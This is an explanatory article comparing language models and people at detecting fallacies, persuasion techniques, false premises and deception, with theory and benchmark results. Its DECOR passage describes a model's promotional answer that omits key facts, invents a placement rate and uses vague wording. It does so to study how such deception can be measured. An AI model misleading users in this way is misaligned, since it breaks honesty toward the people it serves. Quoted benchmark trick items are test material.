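# Detecting fallacies and deceptive reasoning in text: how language models compare with people

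## What fallacies, persuasion techniques and deceptive texts are, and how models are tested on them

Fallacy and deception detection means spotting bad arguments, manipulative wording, hidden false assumptions and lies in a text. People do it when they read an advertisement or listen to a politician. Researchers have been building tests of it for computers since at least 2017, and most recent ones are for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

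One such test, from *When LLMs Meet Cunning Texts* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), includes a question taken from a Chinese humour forum. The writer deposited money in a cash machine, has forgotten which one, and asks what to do because the bank has several that look the same. The question is grammatical and the worry sounds natural, but a reader has to notice that the money went into an account and can be withdrawn from any of the machines. In January 2024, ChatGPT-3.5's answer did not point this out and gave sensible-sounding advice instead.

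The sample entry in Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a public contest for fallacy detectors, shows a different, everyday kind of fallacy. In a comment about used cars, the writer says that a friend's Honda died at 80,000 miles and that their own Honda's transmission failed twice, then concludes that the whole brand is overrated, whatever the reliability charts show. Every fact in the comment may be true, but a reader has to notice that it generalizes from two cars to millions.

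Several studies report that people see through misleading texts more easily than models do. On trick questions, people have scored above 90%, while models from 2023 and 2024 scored clearly lower. But *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that cues about an argument's source bias people's fallacy judgments more than models'. A popular explanation for people's advantage is that seeing through a misleading text takes a feel for language more than explicit logic. Whether that is right, and on which tasks people do better, depends on what each study measured, and studies often use the same words for quite different things.

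### Fallacies, persuasion techniques, false premises and lies

An argument is a conclusion with one or more premises meant to support it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that "seems to be better than it really is". *MAFALDA* (Helwe, Calamai and colleagues, 2023), a widely used collection of labelled fallacies, uses a stricter definition, in which the premises do not entail the conclusion, meaning that the premises could all be true and the conclusion still false.

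Taken literally, the strict definition counts far too many arguments as fallacies. "The doctor looked at the X-ray and says it's broken, so it's broken" is a good argument, even though the premise doesn't guarantee the conclusion. The strict definition also misses begging the question, where the premise repeats the conclusion in other words. Such a premise entails the conclusion but gives nobody a reason to believe it. A more workable definition is that a fallacy is an argument that seems to support its conclusion but doesn't, or supports it far less than it seems to. How much less is a matter of judgment, which causes problems when people have to label examples.

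A persuasion technique is any device that influences a reader by means other than good reasons. *A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) lists 25 techniques in six groups. Four of the groups contain arguments: attacks on reputation, justifications such as an appeal to popularity, simplifications, and distractions. The other two, calls (slogans, for instance) and manipulative wording (loaded language, repetition, deliberate vagueness), are not arguments, so they cannot be fallacies. In the Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts that Piskorski and colleagues labelled, half of all sentences contained at least one technique.

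A text can use persuasion techniques without being false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compares a standard list of 23 techniques, drawn up for news articles, with 48 strategies found in fact-checked misinformation. Twenty of the 23 techniques have a counterpart among the strategies, but the news rhetoric need not be false, while misinformation often also degrades or fakes the evidence.

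A false premise is a different fault from a fallacy. Helwe and colleagues give the example "All Americans love Trump, and therefore Biden loves Trump", where the premise is false but the reasoning is valid. In a question, the false premise is usually a presupposition, something the question takes for granted. The textbook case is "Are you still a member of the Ku Klux Klan?", because answering either yes or no concedes past membership. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) notes that even models trained for the purpose have trouble identifying and refuting false presuppositions. The cash-machine question also contains a false presupposition. It is a trick text, which is a short text, often a joke, that hides a false premise, a play on words or a faulty inference.

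Whether a statement is a lie depends on what its author believes. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, under which a person lies by telling someone else something they believe to be false, intending the other person to believe it. Someone who sincerely but wrongly says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction has not lied. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner lies when he invents a hiding place for his comrade, even though the comrade happens to be there.

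Deception includes more than lying, because a true statement can also mislead. Suppose John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but leaves out that she had a date with him last night. PhilPapers' *lying vs misleading* gives an older example in which Saint Athanasius, in a rowing boat, tells pursuers who do not recognise him that Athanasius is "not far away". Some philosophers would call any statement made to deceive a lie, but most distinguish lying from misleading.

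These categories come apart in both directions. The Honda owner probably means every word, so that comment is a fallacy with no deception in it. Mary deceives without a fallacy or a false statement. And a threat can be manipulative while its logic is in order: "join our demonstration or we will evict you from your apartment" gives the tenant a perfectly real reason to join. (It would give no reason at all to *believe* that the demonstrators are right, and an argument to that effect would be a fallacy.)

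Each category calls for a different check, so a model's success at detecting one is weak evidence that it can detect another. Finding a fallacy requires examining the step from premises to conclusion, while finding a false premise requires facts about the world. Loaded language is visible in the wording, but a lie may leave no trace in the text because it depends on what the author believes and intends.

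### Trained classifiers and prompted models

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developers adjust millions or billions of internal numbers until it gets good at guessing the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of writing. They then usually train it further to follow instructions. Any ability it has to handle arguments comes from this training rather than from programmed rules of logic.

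Researchers use such models as detectors in two ways. The first is to build a classifier by training a model, often a small one, on correctly labelled examples. Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, trained a model called ModernBERT to sort each comment into one of eight fallacy types or "none", the only nine labels it can produce. The second is to ask a general model without giving it any labelled examples (a "zero-shot" test). Helwe and colleagues' prompt, for instance, contains a definition of fallacy, a list of type names, the text, and the sentence to label. Some researchers also have the model write out intermediate reasoning before its answer, a method called chain-of-thought.

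A trained classifier learns the patterns in its training data, including accidental ones. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) cites work in which trained versions of BERT, an older small model, performed poorly on unfamiliar data while prompted models still performed well. But if a prompt gives only a name like "causal oversimplification", it doesn't specify which cases the labellers counted under that name. A prompted model's low score may therefore reflect a different convention rather than a failure to detect what is wrong with the text.

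### The tasks

Detection means deciding whether a text contains a fallacy, a persuasion technique or a lie, and classification means naming the type. Singh and colleagues argue that these are separate tasks. A program might distinguish every appeal to authority from every slippery slope and still fail to identify which appeals to authority are fallacious. A climate argument that cites a climatologist can be sound, but the same argument citing a talk-show host is a fallacy. Theorists call the pattern these arguments share an argumentation scheme, and they call the check that separates them (is this person an expert in the field?) a critical question. Touché scores detection and classification separately, and its organisers chose the sound arguments for their resemblance to particular fallacies.

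Tests also differ in the unit of text they use. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes two contests on Italian social media posts. In one, entrants identify which of 20 fallacy types occur anywhere in a post, and in the other they mark the exact passage containing each one.

Explanation tasks, in which the model has to say what is wrong with a trick text, are closer to what a reader does. To save labour, researchers often have another language model, called a model judge, mark the answers. In Li and colleagues' test, GPT-4 marked them from 1 to 10 using a reference answer. A judge can fall for the same trick as the model it is marking. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *RuozhiBench*, another set of trick questions, that this sometimes happened even when the judge was given an analysis of the trick.

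Partly for that reason, they built a second version in which the model only chooses the better of two answers. This makes marking trivial, but random guessing scores 50% (25% in Li and colleagues' version, which has four options). A model might also pick a right answer that it would not have produced unaided.

Resisting an argument is a different sort of test altogether. Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, use factual questions with one checkable answer, such as which element is the most abundant in the Earth's crust. The procedure runs as follows:

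1. Ask the question. If the model gets it wrong, stop, since there is no correct belief to attack.
2. State the false answer ("silicon") with no argument. If the model accepts it, stop again, since it would have given way to anything.
3. Present a fallacious argument for the false answer, for example that sand is mostly silicon dioxide and so silicon must dominate the crust. Ask the original question again. Do this up to three times.

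The score is the share of the remaining questions on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer. The two screening steps remove most of the cases where the model lacked the relevant knowledge or was merely agreeable, which makes the result much easier to interpret. A related ability is fallacy awareness, which is detecting a fallacy in a conversation without being told to look for one. For a user who suspects nothing, this ability probably matters most.

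### Precision, recall and the cost of false alarms

Suppose a detection test has 100 texts, 50 with a fallacy and 50 sound. A flagged fallacy is a true positive (TP) and a missed one a false negative (FN). A sound text that the detector flags is a false positive (FP), and one that it passes is a true negative (TN). The usual scores are:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flags that are right.
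- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real fallacies that the detector flags.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which drops sharply if either is low.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of sound texts that the detector wrongly flags.

Here is how three imaginary detectors would do.

| Detector | TP | FN | FP | TN | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-positive rate |
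|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 100% |
| Balanced | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% |
| Cautious | 20 | 30 | 1 | 49 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 2% |

The detector that flags everything is useless, even though it has perfect recall. Its F1 is still higher than that of the cautious detector, which is almost always right when it flags a text. On a test with no sound texts, the detector that flags everything would score 1.00 on every measure. This is a problem in practice because, as Singh and colleagues point out, some well-known fallacy collections have no class for sound texts.

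Precision also depends on the share of texts that contain a fallacy. If only 10 of 100 texts contain one, the balanced detector will catch 8 of them and wrongly flag 18 of the other 90. Its precision falls from 0.80 to 0.31, although its recall and false-positive rate stay the same.

A model can catch nearly all false presuppositions by rejecting most presuppositions, including true ones. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, had models check the presuppositions of questions about cancer. Gemini 3 Flash, with web search, rejected 96 of 100 false presuppositions but also 80 of 116 true ones. It did better on a set of simpler encyclopedic questions, accepting about three quarters of the true presuppositions, but the smaller models still rejected most of them. Wang and colleagues also examined 100 questions that real users had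 put to a chatbot and found a false presupposition in only about 13. At that rate, the methods that were best at catching false presuppositions gave worse answers overall than asking the model the question directly.

When a test has many types, researchers compute F1 for each type and combine the results. A macro average counts every type equally, while a micro average pools all the cases, so common types dominate. The two averages can differ widely. A simple classifier that Piskorski and colleagues trained on Bulgarian debates scored 0.34 by the micro average and 0.19 by the macro average.

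### Agreement between people, and human baselines

Every one of these scores assumes that the labels are right, and the labels come from people. To see how far the labellers agree, researchers correct for luck. If two people each flag 90 of 100 texts at random, they will agree on about 82 of them without having read a word. The standard correction is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

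Kappa is 0 for a pair who label at random and 1 for perfect agreement. Singh and colleagues had two people sort 183 texts into three categories. The pair agreed on 86.3%, for a kappa of 0.74, which implies that they would have agreed on roughly 47% by chance. Kappa is often lower for fallacies. Helwe and colleagues reviewed earlier collections and found a kappa of 0.79 where labellers only had to spot personal attacks, but about 0.52 in a collection with eight types of fallacy.

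Disagreement that large also limits what a human baseline can show. A human baseline is the score people get on the same task under stated conditions. Helwe and colleagues' baseline came from only four volunteers and 20 texts, and some of the volunteers needed up to four hours. The volunteers averaged an F1 of 0.186 at naming the exact fallacy, while GPT-3.5 scored 0.138 on the full set of 200 texts. People did better, but their score was low, the sample was tiny, and the model is now very old. When the researchers used each volunteer's answers in turn as the answer key and marked the other three against it, the best average was 0.144. Many of the volunteers' apparent errors were probably disagreements about what to call the fallacy or where in the text it began.

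## Theory: why a fallacy can read like a sound argument

A reader can spot some fallacies from their form alone. "If it rained, the street is wet. It didn't rain, so the street is dry" is invalid whatever replaces the rain and the street. Philosophers call these formal fallacies (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). But most fallacies that researchers test models on are informal. An appeal to authority has the same form in a good argument as in a bad one, so the fault in the bad one must lie in something other than its form.

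Theorists disagree about where a fallacy goes wrong. The philosopher Douglas Walton, who catalogued the patterns of everyday argument, looked for the fault in an argument's unstated premises. The psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford ask how far the evidence should change a listener's mind. The Dutch scholars Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst look at how people conduct the discussion, in a theory called pragma-dialectics.

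### Walton's schemes and critical questions

Walton (2010), in *Why Fallacies Appear to be Better Arguments Than They Are*, works through the scheme for expert opinion. In the version he settles on, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- E is an expert.
- E asserts that A is true.
- If E is an expert and E asserts that A is true, then A is true.
- Therefore, A is true.

The third premise is a rule with exceptions, like "birds fly". Experts are sometimes wrong, so the argument supports its conclusion only until someone finds a reason to drop it. The critical questions are a list of places to look for such a reason. Suppose a newspaper column argues that a certain glacier will be gone by 2050 because a climatologist says so. The six questions, applied to that column, are:

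1. **Expertise.** How credible is she as an expert? She may run a research group, or she may have left science after her degree.
2. **Field.** Is the claim in her field? A specialist in hurricanes may know little about glaciers.
3. **Opinion.** What did she actually say? "Could be gone by 2050 if emissions keep rising" doesn't imply that it will be gone.
4. **Trustworthiness.** Is she personally reliable, or does she have a record of bias or dishonesty?
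5. **Consistency.** Do other glacier experts agree?
6. **Backup evidence.** Does her statement rest on measurements, or was it an offhand remark?

The questions differ in who has the burden of proof. Anyone who appeals to an expert assumes that the expert is credible, speaks within her field, said what the arguer reports and has evidence. A critic only has to question one of these assumptions to suspend the argument until the arguer answers. But a critic who questions the expert's trustworthiness or consistency must bring some evidence, because nobody has to prove in advance that an expert is honest.

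Walton begins his explanation of why fallacies deceive with mental shortcuts, which psychologists call heuristics. Many work well. For example, a doctor can sort heart-attack patients by risk with at most three checks. Blood pressure below 91 means high risk, age under 62.5 means low risk, and the remaining cases depend on whether the heartbeat is fast. Walton cites a finding that this rule sorted patients more accurately than some much more complex statistical methods.

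The shortcut for expert opinion, which Walton calls a parascheme, is "an expert says A, therefore A". It keeps the two premises visible in the text and omits the rest, including everything the critical questions cover. In this form, a good appeal to an expert looks the same as a bad one, and a reader in a hurry will accept both. Singh and colleagues paraphrase the idea by saying that a fallacy "borrows the form of a legitimate scheme" and fails at a step that a surface reading doesn't expose.

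The argument from ignorance works the same way. Historians have found no evidence that Roman soldiers received medals after death, and it is reasonable to conclude that they didn't. The unstated premise is that the records would show such awards if they had existed. That premise is plausible after a long search through good records. It is less plausible when a security check finds nothing against a suspected spy, since Kim Philby passed such checks. A reader who goes straight from "no evidence of A" to "not A" skips this premise, which the conclusion depends on.

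Walton offered this as a hypothesis and reported no experiment. It also covers only some fallacies. Walton lists twelve that schemes can help to analyse, among them slippery slope, false analogy and appeal to popularity. Equivocation (changing a word's meaning midway), begging the question, red herrings and loaded questions don't seem to fit any scheme. Trick texts such as the cash-machine question rely heavily on these, so Walton's theory can't explain much of what makes such texts hard.

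Even the standard example of a fallacious appeal to authority may not be a fallacy. When a film star who is not a dermatologist recommends an acne cream, the advertisement may present her as an expert. "E is an expert" is then an explicit but false premise, and a false premise is a different fault from a fallacy. Walton finds the charge of fallacy easier to defend when the person is an expert in the wrong field, because the assumption that fails is then unstated. By that standard, citing a talk-show host on the climate is a borderline fallacy, although Singh and colleagues use it as a model example.

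### Whether the schemes are natural kinds

Katzav and Reed (2004), in *On Argumentation Schemes and the Natural Classification of Arguments*, object that some of Walton's classes don't correspond to real types of argument. They want to classify arguments by meaning alone, not wording or context. On their view, an argument represents one fact as making another certain or likely, and two arguments belong to the same type if they use the same relation in the same direction. "The regime fell, because the army attacked" and "A massive force must have attacked, because the regime fell" are therefore different types, since the first runs from cause to effect and the second from effect to cause.

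By this test, the argument from ignorance is not a separate type of argument. Katzav and Reed imagine a doctor who presumes that a medicine has no serious side effects, since she would have known about them. Her real reason is that the medicine passed its trials, which it did because it has no serious side effects. She is therefore reasoning from effect to cause, though her argument sounds like an appeal to what she doesn't know.

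Katzav and Reed concede in a note that this objection need not worry Walton, who defines arguments partly by their use in conversation. It matters more to anyone who marks a model's answers. If a model labels the doctor's argument "causal" and the answer key has "ignorance", the model loses a point because philosophers disagree about how to classify the argument. The disagreement affects detection less, since under either label a reader has to ask whether the trials were thorough enough to catch a side effect.

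People can apparently apply argument schemes consistently when they have written guidelines. In *Revisiting Computational Models of Argument Schemes*, Visser, Lawrence and colleagues had annotators label arguments from the 2016 US presidential debates, once with Walton's typology and once with a rival one. They report substantial agreement for both, so agreement between annotators can show that a typology is usable but not which of the two is right.

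### The Bayesian account

Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, give up the idea that whole types of argument are fallacious. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is a textbook argument from ignorance. "This drug is safe, because fifty studies found no side effects" has the same structure and is quite convincing. The content makes the difference, and Hahn and Oaksford measure its effect with Bayes' theorem:

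P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / [P(e|h) × P(h) + P(e|¬h) × P(¬h)]

Here h is the claim and e is the evidence. The prior, P(h), is how strongly the listener believes the claim before getting the evidence, and P(h|e) is how strongly they should believe it afterwards. P(e|h) is the chance of getting this evidence if the claim is true, and P(e|¬h) is the chance of getting it if the claim is false. The ratio of these two chances, the likelihood ratio, measures how informative the evidence is.

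Take a listener who thinks it 50% likely that the glacier will be gone by 2050. Suppose a climatologist would say so with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false. A talk-show host, who mostly repeats whatever is going round, would say so with probability 0.55 if it were true and 0.5 if it were false. The sums are:

- Climatologist: 0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82
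- Talk-show host: 0.55 × 0.5 / (0.55 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.275 / 0.525 ≈ 0.52

An argument that cites a climatologist and one that cites a talk-show host can both use the words "X says so, therefore it's true." The climatologist's word should change the listener's belief a lot, because its likelihood ratio is 4.5, while the host's, at 1.1, should hardly change it. These ratios come from what the listener knows about climatologists and talk-show hosts, not from the text.

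How convinced a listener should be also depends on their prior. A listener who starts at 10% should end at about 33% after hearing the climatologist and 11% after hearing the host. This listener still doubts the claim but agrees with the first listener about which argument is stronger. Hahn and Oaksford accept that an argument may be a fallacy for one person but not for another, and count this as a strength of the theory.

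Walton's unstated premise about ignorance can be expressed here as a probability. Suppose that each drug trial has a 20% chance of revealing a real side effect, that the trials are independent, and that a safe drug always passes. With a prior of 0.5, one clean trial raises the probability that the drug is safe to only 0.56, since a dangerous drug would pass 80% of the time. Fifty clean trials raise it above 0.999. The ghost argument fails because nobody has a test that would reliably detect the presence or absence of ghosts, and because most people start with a low prior.

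The theory also covers begging the question, because "God exists, because God exists" cannot change anyone's degree of belief. For slippery slope arguments, Hahn and Oaksford also consider how much the listener cares about the outcome. The claim that legalising cannabis will increase heroin use is a stronger objection to legalisation than the claim that it will increase listening to reggae, even if both outcomes are equally likely.

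#### Evidence from people

Hahn and Oaksford set out the account most fully in *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), with experiments on arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) examined how the source and content of an argument combine. In the Bayesian model the two should multiply, so doubt about the source limits how far even a strong argument can persuade. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a source is reliable, and that an unreliable source is no better than a coin toss. Then even perfect evidence from that source can raise the listener's belief in a claim from 50% to at most 80%.

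In their first experiment, 97 sixth-form students in South Wales read short dialogues. In one, Dave tells Jimmy that a drug is safe because he read that either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects. His source was either the journal *Science* or a circular email. The students rated how convinced Jimmy should be. More experiments and a better source both raised the ratings, and the two together raised them by more than the sum of their separate effects.

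In the second, 120 undergraduates rated their own belief that an energy drink works, before and after reading a recommendation from a consumer watchdog or a circular email. The recommendation cited laboratory statistics, endorsements from athletes, or only the drink's bubbles and name. The source made a significant difference only for the endorsements, which were more persuasive when they came from the watchdog.

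These results are evidence against a simple rule in which listeners add a fixed bonus for a good source, but they are weaker evidence for Bayes' theorem. The theorem is compatible with several patterns of results, because the gap between two sources can widen or narrow as the evidence gets stronger, depending on how convinced people already are. The rating scale was also too coarse for the researchers to recover each person's likelihood ratios.

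Harris, Hahn and colleagues (2015) combined the two theories in *The Appeal to Expert Opinion* by turning a scheme for expert opinion into a network of probabilities, with separate terms for expertise and trustworthiness. People's ratings in two experiments broadly fitted the network's predictions. In this combined version, a listener uses the critical questions to decide what to find out, and the probabilities determine how much each answer matters.

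#### Objections to using probabilities

One objection is that people rarely have exact probabilities for their premises. Hahn and Oaksford answer that a rough scale is often enough, such as five steps from "very unlikely" to "almost certain".

Walton defended Theophrastus' rule, an old principle that a chain of deductive arguments is never weaker than its weakest link. But probabilities don't follow this rule. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of following from the one before, the chance of getting through all ten is about 35%. This might partly explain why slippery slope arguments persuade people, since a reader who judges the argument by its weakest step would put its chance of holding at 90%.

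The account measures how strong an argument is, but it gives no threshold below which a weak argument, such as the talk-show host's, becomes a fallacy. That threshold is what labelled test collections most need from the account.

### Fallacies as breaches of the rules of discussion

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst treat an argument as a move in a discussion whose purpose is to resolve a difference of opinion. Such a discussion has rules, such as that anyone who makes a claim has to defend it when challenged and that nobody may silence an opponent by force. In the early version of the theory, a fallacy is a breach of one of these rules. Walton quotes a later definition of a fallacy as a speech act that "prejudices or frustrates efforts to resolve a difference of opinion".

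Walton gives an example of a fault that lies in the discussion. A woman supports a claim with expert medical opinion, and when the other person starts to question it, she replies, "You're not an expert in medicine, are you? Are you a doctor?" He isn't, and the opinion she cited may be excellent, but her reply is still faulty because it leaves him no room to ask a critical question. She is treating a rule with exceptions as if it had none. Walton considers this a more serious fallacy than a careless use of the shortcut. He calls a deliberate trick of this sort a sophism and an honest error of reasoning a paralogism.

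The same sentence can therefore be legitimate in one exchange and a fallacy in another. "You're not a doctor" is a fair thing to say to someone who is about to prescribe antibiotics. Walton (2011), in *Defeasible reasoning and informal fallacies*, similarly argues that some traditional fallacies are reasonable arguments within a properly conducted dialogue.

The theories disagree most clearly about edge cases. Threatening an opponent into silence breaks the rules but doesn't look like a good argument. Van Eemeren doesn't think a fallacy has to look sound, as *Committing Fallacies and the Appearance Condition* notes, whereas Walton devotes his 2010 paper to trying to explain why fallacies do. In the opposite case, two believers in ghosts might agree that ghosts exist because nobody has disproved them. They have broken no obvious rule, but the argument is terrible. Hahn and colleagues base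 their main criticism of pragma-dialectics on this kind of case, arguing that two arguments can share a structure and a setting but differ enormously in how convincing they are.

That criticism seems right for judging a single text, because rules of discussion can't be used to work out whether fifty drug trials are better than one. But the Bayesian account doesn't cover the woman who asks "Are you a doctor?", since her reply doesn't weaken the medical evidence. Hahn and Oaksford regard the two kinds of theory as complementary, partly because people who silence each other may never hear the strongest argument.

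### How true statements deceive

All of these theories apply even to honest speakers. A theory of deception has to start from what listeners expect of an honest speaker, and it usually draws on the work of the British philosopher Paul Grice. In the 1970s, Grice proposed that people in conversation assume the other person is cooperating. Under his four maxims, a cooperative speaker says as much as the listener needs (quantity), doesn't say things they believe to be false or have no evidence for (quality), is relevant (relation), and is clear (manner).

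Speakers often break a conversational maxim openly, trusting the listener to work out why. Hahn and colleagues discuss a reference letter that describes a university applicant, James, as punctual and polite. The praise is true and positive, but it can lower readers' opinion of James, because a referee who had anything better to say would have said it. How far their opinion falls depends on how much they expect the referee to know about him.

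Deception works when the breach is hidden. This is the idea behind information manipulation theory, which the communication researcher Steven McCornack published in 1992. The deceiver breaks a maxim while the listener goes on assuming that the deceiver is following it. (Truth-default theory adds that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious.) Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, apply McCornack's theory to language models, and one of their cases is an answer promoting a college that has low enrolment, no elite partnerships and no placement rates to show. Such a promotion could mislead in four ways:

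- **Quantity:** it leaves out that the college has no elite partnerships.
- **Quality:** it invents a placement rate for graduates.
- **Relation:** it answers a question about low enrolment by praising the mentorship.
- **Manner:** it promises "dynamic pathways into industry", which could mean almost anything.

Only the second is a lie. An attentive reader could notice the third and fourth from the wording, at least if they can compare the answer with the question. The first leaves no trace, and an ordinary reader of the prospectus has no list of the facts to check it against. DECOR can look for it because the system starts from the facts the model had when it wrote the answer. It splits them into single statements, weights each from 1 to 3 for importance, and has a language model score how badly the answer treats each statement on the four dimensions.

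Even with the list, a high score doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, since a careless writer can also omit an important fact. Cai and colleagues deliberately leave out intention because nobody knows how to measure it from text alone. They average the four scores for each fact, so an answer can completely conceal a decisive fact and still get a low score for it. If the answer does nothing else wrong with that fact, the fact scores 1 on quantity and 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.25.

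### Predictions that experiments can test

If an argument is fallacious because it leaves a critical question unanswered, a good test needs pairs of arguments that use the same scheme on the same topic, only one of which answers the question. A detector that has learned only to recognise the scheme will treat both alike, so it will either miss the fallacy or flag the sound argument. Singh and colleagues ran this kind of test on models.

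Walton's theory implies that people miss fallacies when they think quickly and automatically, and catch them by checking slowly and deliberately. They should therefore do worse under time pressure and better with the critical questions in front of them. This is nearly the opposite of the popular explanation that people see through misleading texts by a feel for language. Both could be true of different texts. A fluent speaker may notice a play on words at once, but to catch a bad appeal to authority, someone has to stop and ask who the authority is. Walton's theory is about human minds, so whether it also applies to a model that reasons in writing before it answers is a separate question.

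A natural way to test the Bayesian account is to vary an argument's source. Changing "a climatologist" to "a talk-show host" in an otherwise identical text should shift a good judge's rating a lot, while swapping one invented name for another should shift it very little. Under this account, people with different beliefs about a topic may also disagree on whether an argument is a fallacy but agree on which of two arguments is stronger. If so, some of the poor agreement in fallacy collections comes from asking labellers for a yes or a no, and asking them to rank arguments instead should improve agreement.

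Pragma-dialectics and information manipulation theory both imply that a passage often can't be judged on its own. Seeing the earlier turns of a conversation should change how people judge a reply like "You're not a doctor". Knowing what the speaker knew should help people most with omissions and least with vague wording, which is already visible in the text. A detector that seems to find omissions from the message alone is probably using some other cue, such as style or topic.

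## Tests built from trick texts that people wrote for fun

Ruozhiba, which means roughly "moron forum", is a board on Baidu Tieba, a large Chinese forum site. Its users amuse each other with questions and remarks that sound reasonable at first but don't make sense. Researchers wanted the posts because people who read Chinese usually see the joke at once, while the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 often answered seriously. The posts also come from real life rather than a logic course.

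In one post about learning to swim, the writer asks whether beginners who are afraid of choking could put their heads on the shore before they get into the water. The trick is easy to miss because people can rest their heads on the bank, and swimming teachers do give odd-sounding advice about where to put your head. But here the swimmer would have to get into the water and leave the head behind, which would be fatal.

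Two of the best models of early 2024 missed this. Baidu's ERNIE-Bot 4.0 replied that putting the head on the bank was not standard practice in swimming lessons and advised against it. GPT-4-Turbo suggested practising at the water's edge, with the head in the water, to learn breath control. Answers like ERNIE-Bot's are hard to mark because the advice is correct but doesn't indicate that the head would have to be separated from the body.

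### Choosing an explanation and naming the trick

The swimming post comes from FLUB, a collection Li and colleagues published in 2024. They started with 9,927 posts. Annotators kept the 834 that were trick texts and rewrote them as complete sentences. Just over half contain a reasoning error. In one, the writer surveys nursing homes and concludes that the country is ageing badly. Another 29% are word games, such as the claim that because people are 70% water, seven out of ten people must be water in disguise.

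In FLUB's three tasks, a model chooses the right explanation of a post from four options, picks the type of trick from a list, and writes its own explanation. For the first task, three annotators each wrote three wrong explanations of every post, with instructions to imitate the mistakes a language model would make. A senior annotator kept the three most challenging of the nine.

| | Choosing the explanation (accuracy, %) | Naming the type (F1, out of 100) |
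|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 50.5 | 3.1 |
| ERNIE-Bot 4.0 | 75.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 79.4 | 12.3 |
| People | 93.4 | 63.7 |

Asking the models to reason step by step changed the top scores only a little, to 82.7 and 14.4.

The human results on FLUB come from three people who had not worked on it before and got only a brief introduction to the tasks. Three testers are enough to show that some people can handle the posts, but they show almost nothing about how much readers differ. Someone who has never spent time on Chinese forums might do much worse. The testers' 14-point lead over GPT-4-Turbo is probably real, and every model outside the top two was at least 34 points behind them. But if a later model scored 90 or 95, three testers would be too few to tell whether it had overtaken people in general.

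The testers also got about one question in fifteen wrong. Some of those errors will be careless mistakes. In other cases, the joke may have two reasonable explanations, or one of the "wrong" options may be defensible. Models lose points on such questions for the same reason, so the realistic maximum score is below 100%.

Even people scored only 63.7 on naming the type, although they evidently understood most of the posts. Much of the difficulty comes from the labels. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Socrates or Smartypants*, object that FLUB's types overlap, since "lame joke" covers ignorance of common sense and "factual error" covers ignorance of facts. FLUB labels the question about the forgotten cash machine a lame joke, but a newcomer could easily call it a factual error. FLUB's annotators agreed fairly well (a kappa of about 0.77), but they had practised on sample posts first.

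GPT-4-Turbo picked the right explanation four times out of five, so it must have noticed something about the tricks. The gap between 12 and 64 arises mostly because people were much better at guessing how the researchers had sorted the posts, which is a real difference but less interesting than a gap in seeing through them. Consistent with this, the five strong models that Li and colleagues tried with worked examples in the prompt generally improved with more examples, although a single example sometimes made them worse.

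Li and colleagues did not score people on the written explanations, because GPT-4 did the marking and they thought it unreasonable to have it mark people. They asked human raters to check its marks on 50 posts. The raters ranked five models in roughly the same order as GPT-4 did, but gave every model lower marks. GPT-4-Turbo's explanations got 8.6 out of 10 from GPT-4 and 7.1 from the raters.

### One set of answers, three different scores

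Chatbot users don't normally supply four answers to choose from, so open questions are a more natural test. Zhai and colleagues built RuozhiBench around open questions in February 2025. They extracted more than 8,000 questions from 86,000 forum entries, then dropped those that relied heavily on Chinese culture or would not translate well. The remaining 677 questions are in Chinese and English. Annotators corrected 319 of the machine translations to preserve the meaning and the trick. One question asks why a laptop's fan is still so loud after its owner has pressed mute. Another, which is arguably a reasonable chemistry question, asks why blood doesn't rust if it contains iron.

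The paper's abstract reports an accuracy of 62% for the best model, Claude 3 Haiku, and more than 90% for people. Neither number is strong evidence. Three judge models rated each answer from 0 (takes the question at face value) to 4 (fully explains the trap), and the 62% is the average rating converted to a scale of 100, not the share of correct answers. The judges disagreed greatly, even though they saw the same answers, instructions and written analysis of each trick.

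| Judge | Rating of Claude 3 Haiku | Judge's top model |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38.4 | Mixtral 8x22B (38.5) |
| GPT-4o | 60.7 | Llama 3.1 70B (65.3) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.0 | Claude 3 Haiku (87.0) |

Each of the three judges ranks a different model first. On half of the answers, the average ratings from the Claude judge and the Llama judge were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. A good model's score therefore depends heavily on which judge rates it. The judges agree more at the bottom of the ranking, where all three put the same two tiny models last.

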